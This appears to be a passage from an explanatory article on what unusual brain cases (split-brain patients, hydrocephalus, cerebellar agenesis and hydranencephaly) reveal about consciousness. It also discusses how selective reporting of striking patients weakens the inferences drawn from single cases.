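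These patients, like earlier ones, could not compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. But they could report that a stimulus had appeared, wherever it was in the visual field, and they did well above chance at reporting its location, orientation and identity. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even on trials where they felt very confident, which Pinto's team used as a sign of conscious perception. The classic account predicts instead that they could name only what appeared on the right and respond with the left hand only to what appeared on the left. The team concluded that the operation divides visual perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

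Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, including Gazzaniga, replied in a 2018 letter, *Unifying control over the body*, that such results do not require a single perceiver. One alternative is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere makes a small eye or face movement that the other can detect and interpret. In a 1971 study, a patient called L.B. could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger digits. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Reaction times could have revealed a strategy like this, but Pinto's team had not reported them for the experiments with spoken answers.

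Another possibility is that a hemisphere can partly control the hand on its own side. A patient called J.W. saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, and his left hand drew both, as if the hemispheres had shared the two words. But when he saw "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and a dog. He never drew the food, which would have required combining the words. Each hemisphere probably contributed its own picture through the same hand. Some crude information, particularly about location, may also cross through the connections below the cortex that remain after surgery.

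Volz and colleagues think there are two streams, and cite a 1994 experiment in which people searched for a target among other patterns. Split-brain patients searched about twice as fast when the patterns were spread across both halves of the visual field, so that each hemisphere searched half of them. Healthy people were no faster with this arrangement. The result is good evidence that the hemispheres search independently, but weaker evidence that each has experiences, because even a healthy brain runs many unconscious processes in parallel.

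In a review, De Haan and colleagues, including both Pinto and Volz, set out what the two sides accept. All the patients tested so far can detect and locate stimuli across the whole visual field, but most cannot compare the shapes or identities of objects on opposite sides of it. The reviewers agreed that the evidence does not show whether there is one conscious agent or two. They suggested asking a patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining something, which a scanner could detect in each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres regularly made different choices, that would be strong evidence against a single mind.

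Whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two matters for theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory predicts two, because each half of a split brain is far more integrated than the whole. Global workspace theory seems to predict two as well, since each hemisphere can broadcast from its own prefrontal hub. According to de Haan and colleagues, recurrent processing theory allows one mind to have experiences that its brain has not integrated. *Visual integration across fixation*, a 2023 study from Pinto's side, provides further evidence that fits this last view. The patient's brain no longer combined visual information across the midline automatically, but the patient could still combine it deliberately and did not notice anything missing.

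The patients' sense of being one person does not settle the matter. De Haan, Scholte and colleagues (2021), in *Singularity and consciousness*, argue that a feeling of being one self could coexist with several separate experiences. They think the feeling may arise because a person has only one body to act with.

### Years of adjustment

The patients in this dispute had their operations many years before the tests, so they had time to learn behaviours, such as cross-cueing, that coordinate their hemispheres. Their brains may also have reorganised.

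The visual system can adapt quickly to damage. An injury had destroyed the primary visual cortex in one hemisphere of a First World War veteran's brain, leaving him blind in half of his visual field. People normally see most sharply at the point they are looking at, which for him was at the edge of what he could still see. Experiments published in 1922 found that his point of sharpest vision had moved towards the middle of the remaining field, and that it shifted with the size and distance of the objects in front of him. *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* (2014) retells the case and notes that the change was quick and unconscious, so training cannot explain it. A researcher who tested him later would have been studying a visual system that had already adapted to the injury.

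The effects are greatest when the brain never had the missing part. Some people are born without a corpus callosum, and many of them do not have the difficulties of split-brain patients. Some of their brains have unusual fibre tracts that cross through the midbrain and link the parietal lobes. Sperry described one such person, a college student who had speech in both hemispheres. The student's grades were fair to good in courses that relied on language but poor in geometry and geography, and Sperry inferred that language had taken over parts of the right hemisphere that normally handle space. These cases show that a brain can integrate information without a corpus callosum, but not that an adult who loses one can do the same.

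Evidence about reorganisation after a callosotomy is mixed. Roland, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity*, scanned 22 patients before and after surgery to measure functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two regions rises and falls together. Connectivity between the hemispheres dropped markedly, especially between the parts of the frontal and parietal lobes that combine information from several senses. The few patients followed for several years showed no sign of recovery. But researchers who scanned a patient four decades after a commissurotomy found that some networks still spanned both hemispheres. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, an fMRI study of split-brain patients, suggests that these networks rely on routes below the cortex.

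The study by Roland and colleagues is better designed because it includes a baseline for each patient. Nobody had scanned the other patient before surgery, so the surviving networks might have been unusually strong all along. But a few years may be too short to show what happens over forty.

### How much the surgeon cut

A simpler explanation for some apparent recovery is that the surgeon may have left part of the corpus callosum uncut. Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga (2000), in *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy*, point out that before magnetic resonance imaging nobody could confirm how much a surgeon had cut, and that few studies published scans even once it was available.

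Patient 2, a woman, had seemed fully split for years, as repeated tests had found no sign that perceptual information crossed between her hemispheres. But an MRI scan five years after her operation showed surviving fibres at both ends of the corpus callosum. She was also 77% accurate at judging whether two words rhymed, one on each side of her visual field, if they both looked and sounded alike, such as "look" and "book". She was at chance when they only looked alike, such as "cough" and "dough", or only sounded alike, such as "rule" and "tool".

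The team then gave Patient 2 pairs of words that combine into an unrelated third word, as "hot" and "dog" do. She drew the combined meaning on every trial, such as a breakfast for "break" and "fast". Patient 1, whose scan showed a complete cut, had never done so. However, Patient 2 could not tell whether two objects on opposite sides matched in colour, size, shape or number.

Funnell and colleagues concluded that the fibres at the front probably carried some information about meaning, while those at the back carried only degraded perceptual information. They suspect that many of the contradictions between split-brain studies come from differences in which fibres surgeons left uncut. This is plausible, but it does not explain Pinto's results, because scans of those patients showed a complete cut.

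### A patient with one centimetre left

The clearest evidence about a remnant comes from a man known as BT. His surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped when an artery in the area became congested, leaving about a centimetre of the splenium. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared him with three people who had complete callosotomies. Unlike them, he had shown none of the usual signs of a split brain at the first bedside tests, and the team found the reason in his MRI scan and the surgeon's notes.

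Anatomists think different parts of the corpus callosum carry different information. Fibres at the front connect the frontal lobes, those towards the rear of the middle section carry touch, and those in the splenium carry vision. The team therefore predicted that BT would be able to transfer only visual information between his hemispheres.

They used five tasks. In the visual task, the patient looked at the examiner's nose and said how many fingers, from one to five, the examiner was holding up on the left or right, so chance was 20%. In a second version, the examiner held up fingers on both sides and the patient said whether the numbers matched, so chance was 50%.

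Two tasks tested touch while the patient wore a blindfold. In the first, the examiner touched a finger and the patient indicated the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other hand. Chance was 20% for BT and LJ, who raised one of five fingers, and 25% for TJ and NR, who pointed with the thumb to one of the other four fingers. In the second, the patient felt common objects with one hand and named them. The team set chance at 20% because there were five objects.

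The last two tasks had no clear chance level, so the team compared the two hands. One task was copying patterns with coloured blocks, which the right hemisphere usually does better. The other was making gestures, such as a thumbs-up, on spoken instruction, which depends on language in the left hemisphere.

The table gives the number of correct answers out of total trials. "Same side" means that one hemisphere could do the task alone, and "crossed" means that information had to pass between the two. For the blocks, these labels depend on the right hemisphere being better at the task.

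| | BT | TJ | LJ | NR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus callosum | about 1 cm left | fully cut | fully cut | fully cut |
| Months since surgery | 70 | 34 | 26 | 6 |
| Counting fingers, same side | 4/4 | 3/3 | not tested | 4/5 |
| Counting fingers, crossed | 4/4 | 0/3 | not tested | 2/5 |
| Locating a touch, same side | 10/10 | 26/26 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| Locating a touch, crossed | 10/10 | 4/30 | 0/3 | 3/8 |
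| Naming objects, same side | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| Naming objects, crossed | 4/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Copying blocks, same side | 8/8 | 5/6 | not tested | 8/8 |
| Copying blocks, crossed | 8/8 | 0/2 | not tested | 8/8 |
| Gestures, same side | 6/6 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 6/6 |
| Gestures, crossed | 6/6 | 4/12 | 0/3 | 5/6 |

BT succeeded at everything. He judged correctly whether the numbers of fingers matched in 9 out of 10 trials, while NR did so in 4 out of 10. His results were the same in a fuller set of tests about 87 months after surgery. The prediction was therefore right only about vision. In a separate brain-imaging study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found widespread connectivity between the hemispheres in patients with partial cuts, even when only a centimetre of splenium remained. Connectivity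 was severely disrupted only in patients with complete cuts.

TJ's results were the most dramatic. When she held an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing, and the examiners stopped after one trial. Yet she located every touch on that hand correctly when she could respond with the same hand. She could not arrange the blocks into a square with her right hand and blamed her eyesight. She then made most of the patterns quickly with her left.

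The numbers of trials are very small, partly because the examiners stopped when patients became frustrated. Bekir and colleagues defined a disconnection as above-chance performance within a hemisphere and chance performance between hemispheres, so they treated a failure to beat chance as evidence that information did not cross. NR named three out of five objects with his left hand (p = 0.058), which counts as a disconnection, while BT named four (p = 0.007), which counts as transfer. If the patients did not know which five objects to expect, the real chance level was lower than 20%, and NR's score may have been above chance too. The evidence that NR has a disconnection comes mainly from the visual tasks and from locating touches. The contrast between BT and TJ is much more convincing, particularly on crossed touches, where TJ scored 4 out of 30 and BT scored 10 out of 10.

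Earlier patients with only the splenium left had given conflicting results. In 1971 Harold Gordon, Bogen and Sperry reported two people with partial cuts and no disconnection, but without a scan nobody could be sure which fibres had survived. In 1989 Gail Risse and colleagues used MRI to confirm the cuts, and found that patients who kept only a third of the splenium could transfer visual information between the hemispheres, but no other kind. But they tested these patients within six months of surgery, perhaps before the brain had time to reorganise. Another patient, J.K.N., also had selective disconnections, and was probably tested within a year. He may also have had less splenium left than BT. If so, the brain may need a minimum number of fibres to compensate.

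Bekir and colleagues favour reorganisation, but they did not test BT soon after his operation, so they cannot say whether he ever had a disconnection. His brain may also have been unusually organised before the operation, though they think this is unlikely to explain his success at locating touches, which depends heavily on transfer between the hemispheres whichever one handles language. Time alone is not enough for reorganisation, since TJ and LJ still had clear disconnections after two years or more. But neither had had as long as BT, and NR had had only six months.

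The result has a precedent in animals. In 1977 Sperry wrote that leaving a strand of about a centimetre intact at the back of the corpus callosum was enough to preserve the perceptual integration that a complete cut eliminated. He estimated that the strand contained several hundred thousand fibres, out of more than 200 million in the human corpus callosum.

Bekir and colleagues also present their three complete cases as evidence against Pinto's claim that control of the body stays unified. They found no sign of unified control, and suggest that cross-cueing explains why Pinto did. But Bekir's patients were 6 to 34 months past surgery, and people may take years to learn cross-cueing, so both sets of results could be accurate for patients at different stages.

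The surviving centimetre of BT's corpus callosum probably joined his hemispheres. If nobody had scanned him or read the surgeon's notes, he would have looked like a person with a fully divided brain whose hemispheres still shared everything, and researchers could have cited him as proof that the corpus callosum is unnecessary for joining them. Nobody can rule out the same mistake in older reports that lack scans.

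Together with his scan, BT's success is strong evidence against the claim that touch must cross through the middle of the corpus callosum, even though he is only one person. The comparison patients make the case much stronger. Their failures show that the tests could detect a disconnection. Their connections below the cortex were also intact, so those connections alone cannot explain BT's success.

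The tests measured whether information crossed between the hemispheres, not how many streams of consciousness there were. Miller nevertheless suggests that connecting the back of the brain may be enough for a unified conscious experience (Fernandez), which would fit theories that place consciousness there. He suspects that the reorganisation happens in the first year after surgery, and his team has begun following patients over time to find out.

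## Striking patients and the problem of outliers

BT interests researchers because he lacks the symptoms that usually follow an operation like his. Most famous patients are unusual in some way, which makes it hard to know what they show about anyone else. A neurologist who sees a hundred people with similar damage will probably write about the surprising one. An editor is more likely to accept that report than one about an ordinary patient, and textbooks and newspapers repeat the reports that surprise people most. Each choice is reasonable, but someone who reads only the published cases cannot tell how many of the other patients were like the famous one.

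Failed replications are also hard to publish. Bartolomeo and colleagues estimate that journals publish around 5% of studies, and complain that some findings about single patients reached the textbooks without enough replication.

### Botallo's error

Leonardo Botallo was an Italian military surgeon who became one of the physicians of Charles IX of France. In 1564 he published a treatise on hay fever, and in a paragraph at the end he announced that he had found a channel in the heart that nobody had noticed before. He had seen it while dissecting a calf's heart. He wrote that it was large in calves, pigs and dogs, and a bit smaller in people.

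Botallo was probably describing either the foramen ovale or the ductus arteriosus. Both let blood bypass the lungs before birth and normally close afterwards. In the few hearts he examined, the channel had stayed open, and he took it for part of normal adult anatomy.

Bartolomeo and colleagues use the story to warn researchers against drawing general conclusions from one patient. Botallo's observation was accurate, and it would have refuted the claim that the channel never survives into adulthood. But he wrongly assumed that other adults were like the ones he had seen.

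### The universality assumption

The neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza influentially defended single-patient research in 1986. He argued that researchers have no principled way to sort patients into groups before studying them. Two people with the same diagnosis may have lost different abilities, so their average score may describe neither of them. He therefore recommended studying patients individually and using each person's pattern of successes and errors to work out how the healthy system must be organised.

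This method relies on the universality assumption, that healthy people share the same basic mental architecture. In Caramazza and Max Coltheart's 2006 version, healthy people may differ in degree, as when one reads faster than another, but not in kind. Two patients may therefore have very different minds after their injuries and still both provide evidence about the architecture they shared beforehand. Caramazza and Coltheart add that research on healthy people depends on the same assumption.

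Bartolomeo and colleagues agree that single cases are valuable. Some conditions are too rare to study in groups, and researchers can test one person for far longer than they could test each of fifty. Individual scans also preserve anatomical details that group studies lose when they fit every brain to a standard template. But the variation between brains that can make group averages misleading also makes it risky to generalise from one person.

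One solution is to give several patients the same tests and analyze each patient separately, which shows whether a pattern recurs without hiding it in a group average. Caramazza took a similar view, holding that one patient could suggest a hypothesis but that researchers should judge it by all the relevant evidence, including other patients. Tim Shallice, another neuropsychologist, pointed out that researchers who treat every patient as unique can never replicate a finding, and that any one patient might have developed a peculiar coping strategy or even be faking.

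When a patient contradicts a well-supported theory, researchers can reject the theory or set the patient aside. Bartolomeo and colleagues think that rejecting the theory should take much stronger evidence than setting the patient aside, because many earlier findings support the theory and one patient can be misunderstood in many ways. This is a sensible starting point, but theorists could use it to dismiss every inconvenient patient. The strength of the evidence from each patient therefore matters.

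### Half of an imagined square

In 1978 Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked two patients with neglect in Milan to describe the city's cathedral square, the Piazza del Duomo, from memory. Both left out details on the left side of the imagined view. When they imagined standing at the opposite end of the square, they again left out details on the left, including ones they had just named. They now named details they had omitted the first time, so they had not forgotten them.

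This condition is called imaginal neglect. From these two patients and later group studies, Bisiach and colleagues concluded in 1981 that neglect results from "a representational map reduced to one half". If so, most people who neglect the left side of what they see should also neglect the left side of what they imagine. In 1994 Bartolomeo and two colleagues tested patients with damage to the right hemisphere, and analysed the results both for the group and for each patient. Only about a third of those with visual neglect showed signs of imaginal neglect, and later studies confirmed that it is fairly uncommon.

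At that rate, two patients picked at random would both have imaginal neglect about one time in nine. The chance is higher if researchers test several people and write about the most striking, so we can learn little from the original report about how common the condition is.

Nobody knows why some patients have imaginal neglect and others don't. Those who do may also have trouble keeping locations in mind or directing their attention deliberately. Perhaps they had unusually vivid mental images before the stroke, so that the right side of an imagined scene captures their attention as real objects do. Some patients had both kinds of neglect at first and recovered only from the visual kind. A researcher who first examined one of them after this recovery would see a dissociation and might conclude that the two kinds had been separate from the start.

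### How much one reported patient is worth

Suppose that, according to some theory, nobody can be conscious without region *R*. Even if this claim is true, a few patients who have supposedly lost *R*, say 2%, will seem conscious because a scan missed a remnant or someone misdescribed the damage or the behaviour. If the claim is false, most patients without *R*, say 90%, will seem conscious, and the others will not because their injuries also destroyed something else. These figures are invented, but they show how much the choice of patient can matter.

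Suppose a researcher picks one patient in advance, such as the next person to arrive at a certain hospital with *R* destroyed, and finds that this patient seems conscious. The probability of this result is 0.90 if *R* is not necessary and 0.02 if it is, so the result favours "not necessary" by 0.90/0.02, or 45 to 1. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 98% confident that *R* is not necessary.

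Someone might learn only that at least one of 200 patients without *R* seems conscious. If *R* is necessary, each patient has a 2% chance of seeming conscious, so the chance that none of the 200 does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, and the chance that at least one does is about 98.2%. If *R* is not necessary, that last chance is almost exactly 100%. The report therefore raises the odds that *R* is not necessary by a factor of only 1/0.982, or about 1.02, and someone who was 50% confident of this should move to about 50.4%.

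Both people may have heard about the same patient. The difference is in how the patient came to their attention, and it grows with the number of patients who could have supplied the story:

| Patients who could have supplied the case | Odds in favour of "not necessary" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 to 1 |
| 5 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 3 to 1 |
| 50 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 200 | 1.02 to 1 |

Unreported patients can also count against the conclusion. Each one who does not seem conscious favours "necessary" by 0.98/0.10, or 9.8 to 1, so two of them outweigh one who does. It therefore helps to know how many people with the same damage do not have blindsight. Large patient databases are useful because they include unremarkable patients.

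The calculation assumes that the patients are independent of one another, that the same rates apply to all of them, and that the reader would have heard of a conscious patient if there had been one. It also assumes that the reader knows only that the patient exists. Published reports give further details, which can change the result a great deal.

Suppose that detailed scans show no trace of *R* and that the patient can talk at length about what they see and feel. If *R* is necessary for consciousness, perhaps only one patient in 10,000 would pass both checks by mistake. The chance of finding at least one such patient among 200 would then be about 2%, which is the figure that matters most. If *R* is not necessary, and at least one conscious patient among the 200 would almost certainly have passed both checks, then finding one favours "not necessary" by about 50 to 1, even though the patient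 was picked for being unusual.

A case can refute the claim that a brain structure is necessary for consciousness, provided that a mistake about what tissue is missing or whether the patient is conscious is unlikely enough. The famous cases of people who apparently lack large parts of their brains vary widely in how well they meet this condition.

### Hydrocephalus and the student with "virtually no brain"

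In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the ventricles, cavities inside the brain. If this happens slowly, the ventricles expand and press the surrounding tissue against the skull. A scan of a severe case can look like a skull full of fluid with a thin rim of brain around the edge, and some writers have taken this as proof that people can think with almost no brain.

Such stories are at least two centuries old. The review *Discrepancy between cerebral structure and cognitive functioning* (2017) includes an 1823 report by Martel about a boy who died at 10. He had lost every sense except hearing, yet seemed mentally unimpaired until his death. Martel wrote that at the autopsy there was "no trace of a brain" in his skull. That cannot be literally true, since the boy would have needed a brainstem to breathe.

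The best-known case comes from the British paediatrician John Lorber. Lewin (1980), in *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?*, quotes him on a university student with an IQ of 126, a first-class degree in mathematics and "virtually no brain". The tissue between the ventricles and the surface of the brain is normally about 4.5 centimetres thick. Lorber said the student's was about a millimetre thick, and guessed that his brain weighed between 50 and 150 grams instead of the usual 1.5 kilograms. According to Reville, in *Maybe our brains aren't so important after all*, Lorber found 60 people whose brain tissue filled only about 5% of the skull, and 30 of them had above-normal intelligence.

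Lorber never published these observations in a scientific journal, as Discover's *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited* points out. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Ninety percent of your brain is (not) useless*, regards the student's story as a sign of how weak the evidence is. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, an essay summarising his objections, gives several reasons. Scanners of the 1970s could not reliably measure a layer one millimetre thick. Half of all people have an IQ above 100, so it would be odd if half of Lorber's most severe cases did too, when many others were seriously disabled. Lorber was also looking for anomalies, and the student stood out among the hundreds of people he had studied.

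Even an accurate measurement would not show how much tissue was missing. Healthy cortex is only a few millimetres thick, and most of the 4.5 centimetres consists of fibres and other structures beneath it. A thin rim might therefore contain a good deal of cortex. The essay also notes that hardly any patients with hydrocephalus and normal abilities have had a detailed scan or an autopsy, so nobody knows how many neurons such people lose.

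In 2007, Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a better-documented patient in *The Lancet*, a 44-year-old man who had developed hydrocephalus at six months old. Surgeons had given him a shunt, a tube that drains the fluid. The shunt needed repair when he was 14, and he came back as an adult because his leg was weak. His scans showed huge ventricles and a thin rim of brain. He had a job, a wife and two children, and an IQ of 75, lower than that of about 95% of people.

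News stories later claimed that he was living without 90% of his brain. The neurologist Steven Novella disagrees in NeuroLogica Blog's *Man Living with 10% of His Brain?* (2016). He thinks nearly all of the man's brain was still there, squeezed into the rim, and that some tissue had probably wasted away over the years, but not much. He compares the man with a patient of his own, whose slow-growing tumour had filled the front half of the skull. Doctors had misdiagnosed this patient with schizophrenia for 20 years. When surgeons removed the tumour, the brain expanded within a week and the patient was able to function fairly normally again. Novella was judging Feuillet's patient from published images, so his estimate of the loss is uncertain too, but his own patient's recovery shows that a brain can be badly compressed without being destroyed.

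Reville presents Feuillet's patient as confirming Lorber's findings, although the patient's IQ was 51 points lower than that of Lorber's student. Other writers have cited a 2012 paper by Oliveira and colleagues, which the journal retracted after it emerged that the brain images came from elsewhere.

Feuillet's patient was clearly conscious, but the scans do not show that he lacked any particular brain region. His case is therefore not a counterexample to claims that a specific region is necessary for consciousness. It does show that consciousness can survive a severe distortion of the brain's shape if the distortion develops slowly.

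People who have had a hemisphere removed or disconnected to treat severe epilepsy are better evidence about missing tissue. They remain conscious, but the operation clearly impairs them. All of them have some paralysis on the opposite side of the body. In one study, only 5 of the 24 adults had paid jobs, though the epilepsy itself had probably harmed many of them.

### Living without a cerebellum

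A few people are born without a cerebellum, a condition called cerebellar agenesis. Researchers who think the cerebellum contributes nothing to consciousness often mention them. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, reports that, as far as anyone can assess, these people have experiences. The effects on their thinking and everyday functioning vary, and some of these people are seriously impaired.

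The inference from preservation is strong here. The cerebellum is large enough that an ordinary scan shows whether it is missing, and at least some people without one can talk about what they experience. This leaves little room for error about whether the cerebellum is missing or whether the person is conscious, even if journals have favoured the least impaired people.

In people born without a cerebellum, other regions may have taken over some of its work, as in people born without a corpus callosum, so these cases don't show that the cerebellum makes no difference to most people's experience. Damage in adulthood is better evidence. Coppola describes a 38-year-old who had hallucinations and uncontrollable bursts of emotion after surgeons removed a tumour from the cerebellum. This case is weak evidence alone, because the tumour or the operation might have disturbed neighbouring tissue. But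 many patients with damage confined to the cerebellum have changes in emotion, planning and memory. They remain conscious, though some aspects of their experience change.

### Children born without most of the cortex

In hydranencephaly, most of the cerebral hemispheres are destroyed before birth, often because of a stroke. The body absorbs the dead tissue, and fluid fills the space it leaves inside a normally shaped skull. The brainstem and cerebellum usually survive. Some of these babies seem healthy for months before developing severe movement problems and often seizures. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, tracked 357 people with the diagnosis and found that many lived for years, although many doctors assume that these babies soon die. The oldest was 35.

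These children matter to the debate between cortical theories and theories that locate a basic form of consciousness in the brainstem. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), Björn Merker argues that the upper brainstem combines information about the surroundings, the body's needs and possible actions, and that this is enough for a basic kind of consciousness. He holds that the cortex greatly enriches what a person is conscious of.

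Merker joined an online group for parents of children with hydranencephaly and read more than 26,000 of their messages. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and recorded four hours of video. The children, aged 10 months to 5 years, smiled, laughed and cried at appropriate times. They responded differently to familiar people and had favourite toys and tunes. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on toys.

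The neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues had reported similar behaviour in 1999. They studied four children at home with caregivers who had bonded with them, and judged all four to be conscious. According to Coppola, the children's neurologists had been certain that all of them would remain in a vegetative state. The children could tell familiar people from strangers and preferred some kinds of music to others. One was fascinated by his reflection, although Scientific American's *Self-Awareness with a Simple Brain* cautions that he may not have known it was his own.

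Aleman and Merker then surveyed caregivers from the support group. The survey was open from 2006 to 2007, and 108 people took part, though not everyone answered every question.

| Question | Number of answers | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is your child aware of his or her surroundings? | 97 | 81% |
| Can your child hear? | 95 | 93% |
| Can your child see? | 91 | 31% (another 39% said sometimes) |
| Does your child know you and your immediate family? | 94 | 91% |
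| Does your child smile? | 95 | 89% |
| Does your child feel pain? | 92 | 96% |
| Have you ever seen your child turn to, touch or rub a part of the body that hurt? | 90 | 9% |
| Does your child reach for objects? | 90 | 26% |
| Does your child say and use any words meaningfully? | 92 | 14% |

A survey of this kind reduces the selection effect, because it shows roughly how common the behaviour is, but it does not remove it. Parents of an unresponsive child may be less likely to join a support group or volunteer for a long questionnaire, so Aleman and Merker are too confident when they say they have no reason to think their sample unrepresentative. But the group had about 200 families, and about 79 caregivers said that their child was aware. Even if every other family had said no, the figure would still be about 40%, so this behaviour is not a rarity picked out of many ordinary cases.

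Parents might also see more in their child's behaviour than is there. Aleman and Merker reply that the caregivers often said no when a yes would have been easy and welcome, as with the question about touching a part that hurt. The caregivers also correctly judged that sight was more impaired than hearing. This is good evidence that they did not just give the most flattering answers, but weaker evidence that they were right about feelings, since a parent can report a smile accurately and still be mistaken about the feeling behind it.

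### How much cortex is left

Most children with hydranencephaly keep some cortex, which is the main obstacle to treating them as counterexamples. If a small amount of working cortex can support consciousness, most of these children might be conscious even if the cortex is necessary. In the worked example, by contrast, only 2% of patients without a necessary region seemed conscious by mistake.

Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, make this objection to Mark Solms, who uses the children to support his brainstem theory. They attribute the condition to blockage of both carotid arteries, probably late in the first three months of pregnancy. Around that time, other arteries start to supply the back of the brain, which would explain why most patients keep some occipital cortex. Since this tissue never lost its blood supply, Ing and colleagues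 see no good reason to think it doesn't work. They also cite a 16-year-old whose scan showed the remaining occipital and frontal cortex taking up glucose, as active tissue does. However, this is only one patient, and the scan can't establish what the living tissue contributes.

Merker had already argued that the remnants are unlikely to explain the children's behaviour. They are often disconnected from the thalamus, and autopsies sometimes find them scarred or malformed. He also points out that visual cortex often survives, while auditory cortex hardly ever does. If the remnants were responsible for the children's responses, the children should see better than they hear, but they usually hear better. The intact auditory pathways in their brainstems would explain their good hearing.

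This is a good reason to think that the brainstem controls the children's responses to sound, but it doesn't rule out that the remaining cortex contributes to any experience they have. Ing and colleagues think that damage to the pathways from the eyes explains the children's poor vision, in which case the occipital cortex could be working without much visual input. But they would still need to explain how such isolated tissue could make a child enjoy a familiar voice or tune.

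A child with no cortex would be more informative. Coppola found one modern case, a three-year-old girl. Clinicians who assessed her scans reported no remaining cortex. Clinicians who had seen her told him that she was not in a vegetative state, and one said she "definitely felt emotions". In 2019 she could recognise her mother's voice and play with her mother. If the reports of her scans and behaviour are both right, she is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can be conscious without a cortex. But much of this comes from private communications to Coppola, and nobody has published a detailed study of her behaviour.

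In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper described a girl with a nonfunctioning thalamus and no nervous tissue above it. Merker mentions her because she smiled in the ordinary human way, which shows that a child can smile without a cortex. This supports his argument that the behaviour of children with hydranencephaly does not come from their remaining cortex. It also makes smiling weaker evidence of consciousness, because a critic can say that the brainstem produces smiles automatically.

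Scanning more of these children would help settle the matter. The results would support Ing and colleagues if the responsive children had more working cortex than the unresponsive ones, and Merker if children with no working cortex were just as responsive.

### A brain that never had a cortex

Another reply is that the children's brains may have reorganised. Ing and colleagues point out that a brain can adapt to injury before birth in ways that an adult brain cannot. So the brainstem or the remaining cortex may have acquired abilities that it lacks in other people. Diana Wrisley, whose granddaughter had hydranencephaly, makes a similar suggestion in a letter in Piccinini's *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*. She thinks losing established connections in the cortex must be different from never having had them.

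Merker thinks reorganisation is unnecessary to explain the children's behaviour, since animals without a cortex behave in similar ways. Rats that have lost their whole cortex can still groom, play, swim, mate and defend themselves. Coppola adds that rats and cats that lose the cortex as adults have surprisingly similar deficits to those that lose it as newborns, although those that lose it early do better at some things, such as caring for their young. This is fairly good evidence that early reorganisation cannot fully explain the behaviour that remains.

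The same is less clearly true of primates, which depend more on the cortex. In experiments published in 1914, Karplus and Kreidl removed both hemispheres from monkeys in two operations, and seven survived for more than a day. Only one recovered substantially. The monkeys still slept and woke, and some moved around and cried out, but Karplus and Kreidl found their lack of facial expression striking. At autopsy, some of the monkeys still had remnants of cortex.

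If reorganisation explains the children's behaviour, their cases could still be counterexamples, but they would not show that an ordinary adult's brainstem can produce consciousness on its own.

### Responses and experience

The remaining question is whether the children's behaviour shows that they feel anything. Aleman and Merker emphasise the children's absence seizures, in which they stare blankly and stop responding for seconds or minutes. Most caregivers who had seen these seizures found it easy to tell when the child was "back", and Aleman and Merker argue that the child must be returning to consciousness. The seizures show that the children have at least two distinct waking states, but critics dispute whether the more responsive one involves experience.

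The psychologist Lawrence Ward (2007) objects that Merker's behavioural signs of consciousness are vague and lead to apparent contradictions about who is conscious. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini is more sympathetic. In *The Ontology of Creature Consciousness* (2007), he finds compelling evidence that the children have creature consciousness, which roughly means being awake and responsive to the world. He thinks it is harder to prove that they have phenomenal consciousness, because they cannot talk. Morin's *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) points out that Merker's definition of consciousness leaves out self-reflection, so Merker's claim is less radical than it may sound.

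Defenders of cortical theories can accept what the caregivers saw and still hold that the behaviour is automatic. Coppola accepts that this is possible, but notes that doctors routinely use behaviour to decide whether other patients are conscious. It would be inconsistent to accept a response as a sign of consciousness in an adult with a head injury but reject it in these children merely because they lack a cortex. Doing so would assume the theory that their cases are supposed to test.

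### What follows for the children's care

In 1994 a task force of several American medical societies published an influential statement, *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state*. Its abstract lists severe congenital malformations of the nervous system among the causes, and the statement gives hydranencephaly as an example. Merker objects to classifying children by their anatomy and says doctors should examine each child's behaviour instead.

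Shewmon's team called the classification a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a child who is expected to be unresponsive may get little stimulation and therefore fail to develop. In the ethics paper *Congenitally decorticate children's potential and rights*, Andersson (2020) also warns that the label has had serious consequences for the children's well-being.

It can affect pain relief too. Merker reports that parents often meet with surprise when they ask for painkillers or an anaesthetic for a crying child during an invasive procedure. Doctors can grant these requests without settling the theoretical dispute. An unnecessary painkiller carries some medical risk, but withholding one from a child who can feel pain may cause severe suffering. Evidence can therefore justify giving pain relief even if it is too weak to refute a theory of consciousness.

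The survey also suggests that a brief hospital examination may underestimate what a child can do. Of 75 written answers about how the children distinguish family from strangers, 60% mentioned withdrawal, avoidance or distress around strangers. One caregiver wrote that the child either screams when strangers approach or acts as if she is asleep. Merker recommends examining the children under the best possible conditions, after treating their other medical problems. Shewmon's team examined children in their homes.

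## Pooling many patients

Many of the problems with case studies come from having only one patient. That person's brain may have been unusual before the injury, the lesion may cover several regions, and journals may have published the case only because the symptoms were surprising. Researchers can reduce these problems with lesion-symptom mapping, in which they study many patients, including typical cases, and identify which locations of damage are associated with which impairments.

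### From scans to a map

Suppose a team wants to find out where in the brain damage causes a loss of colour vision. It recruits 200 people who have had strokes, scans them, and tests everyone's colour vision, whether or not they have complained about it. The analysis has four main steps, which Karnath (2020) covers in a practical guide.

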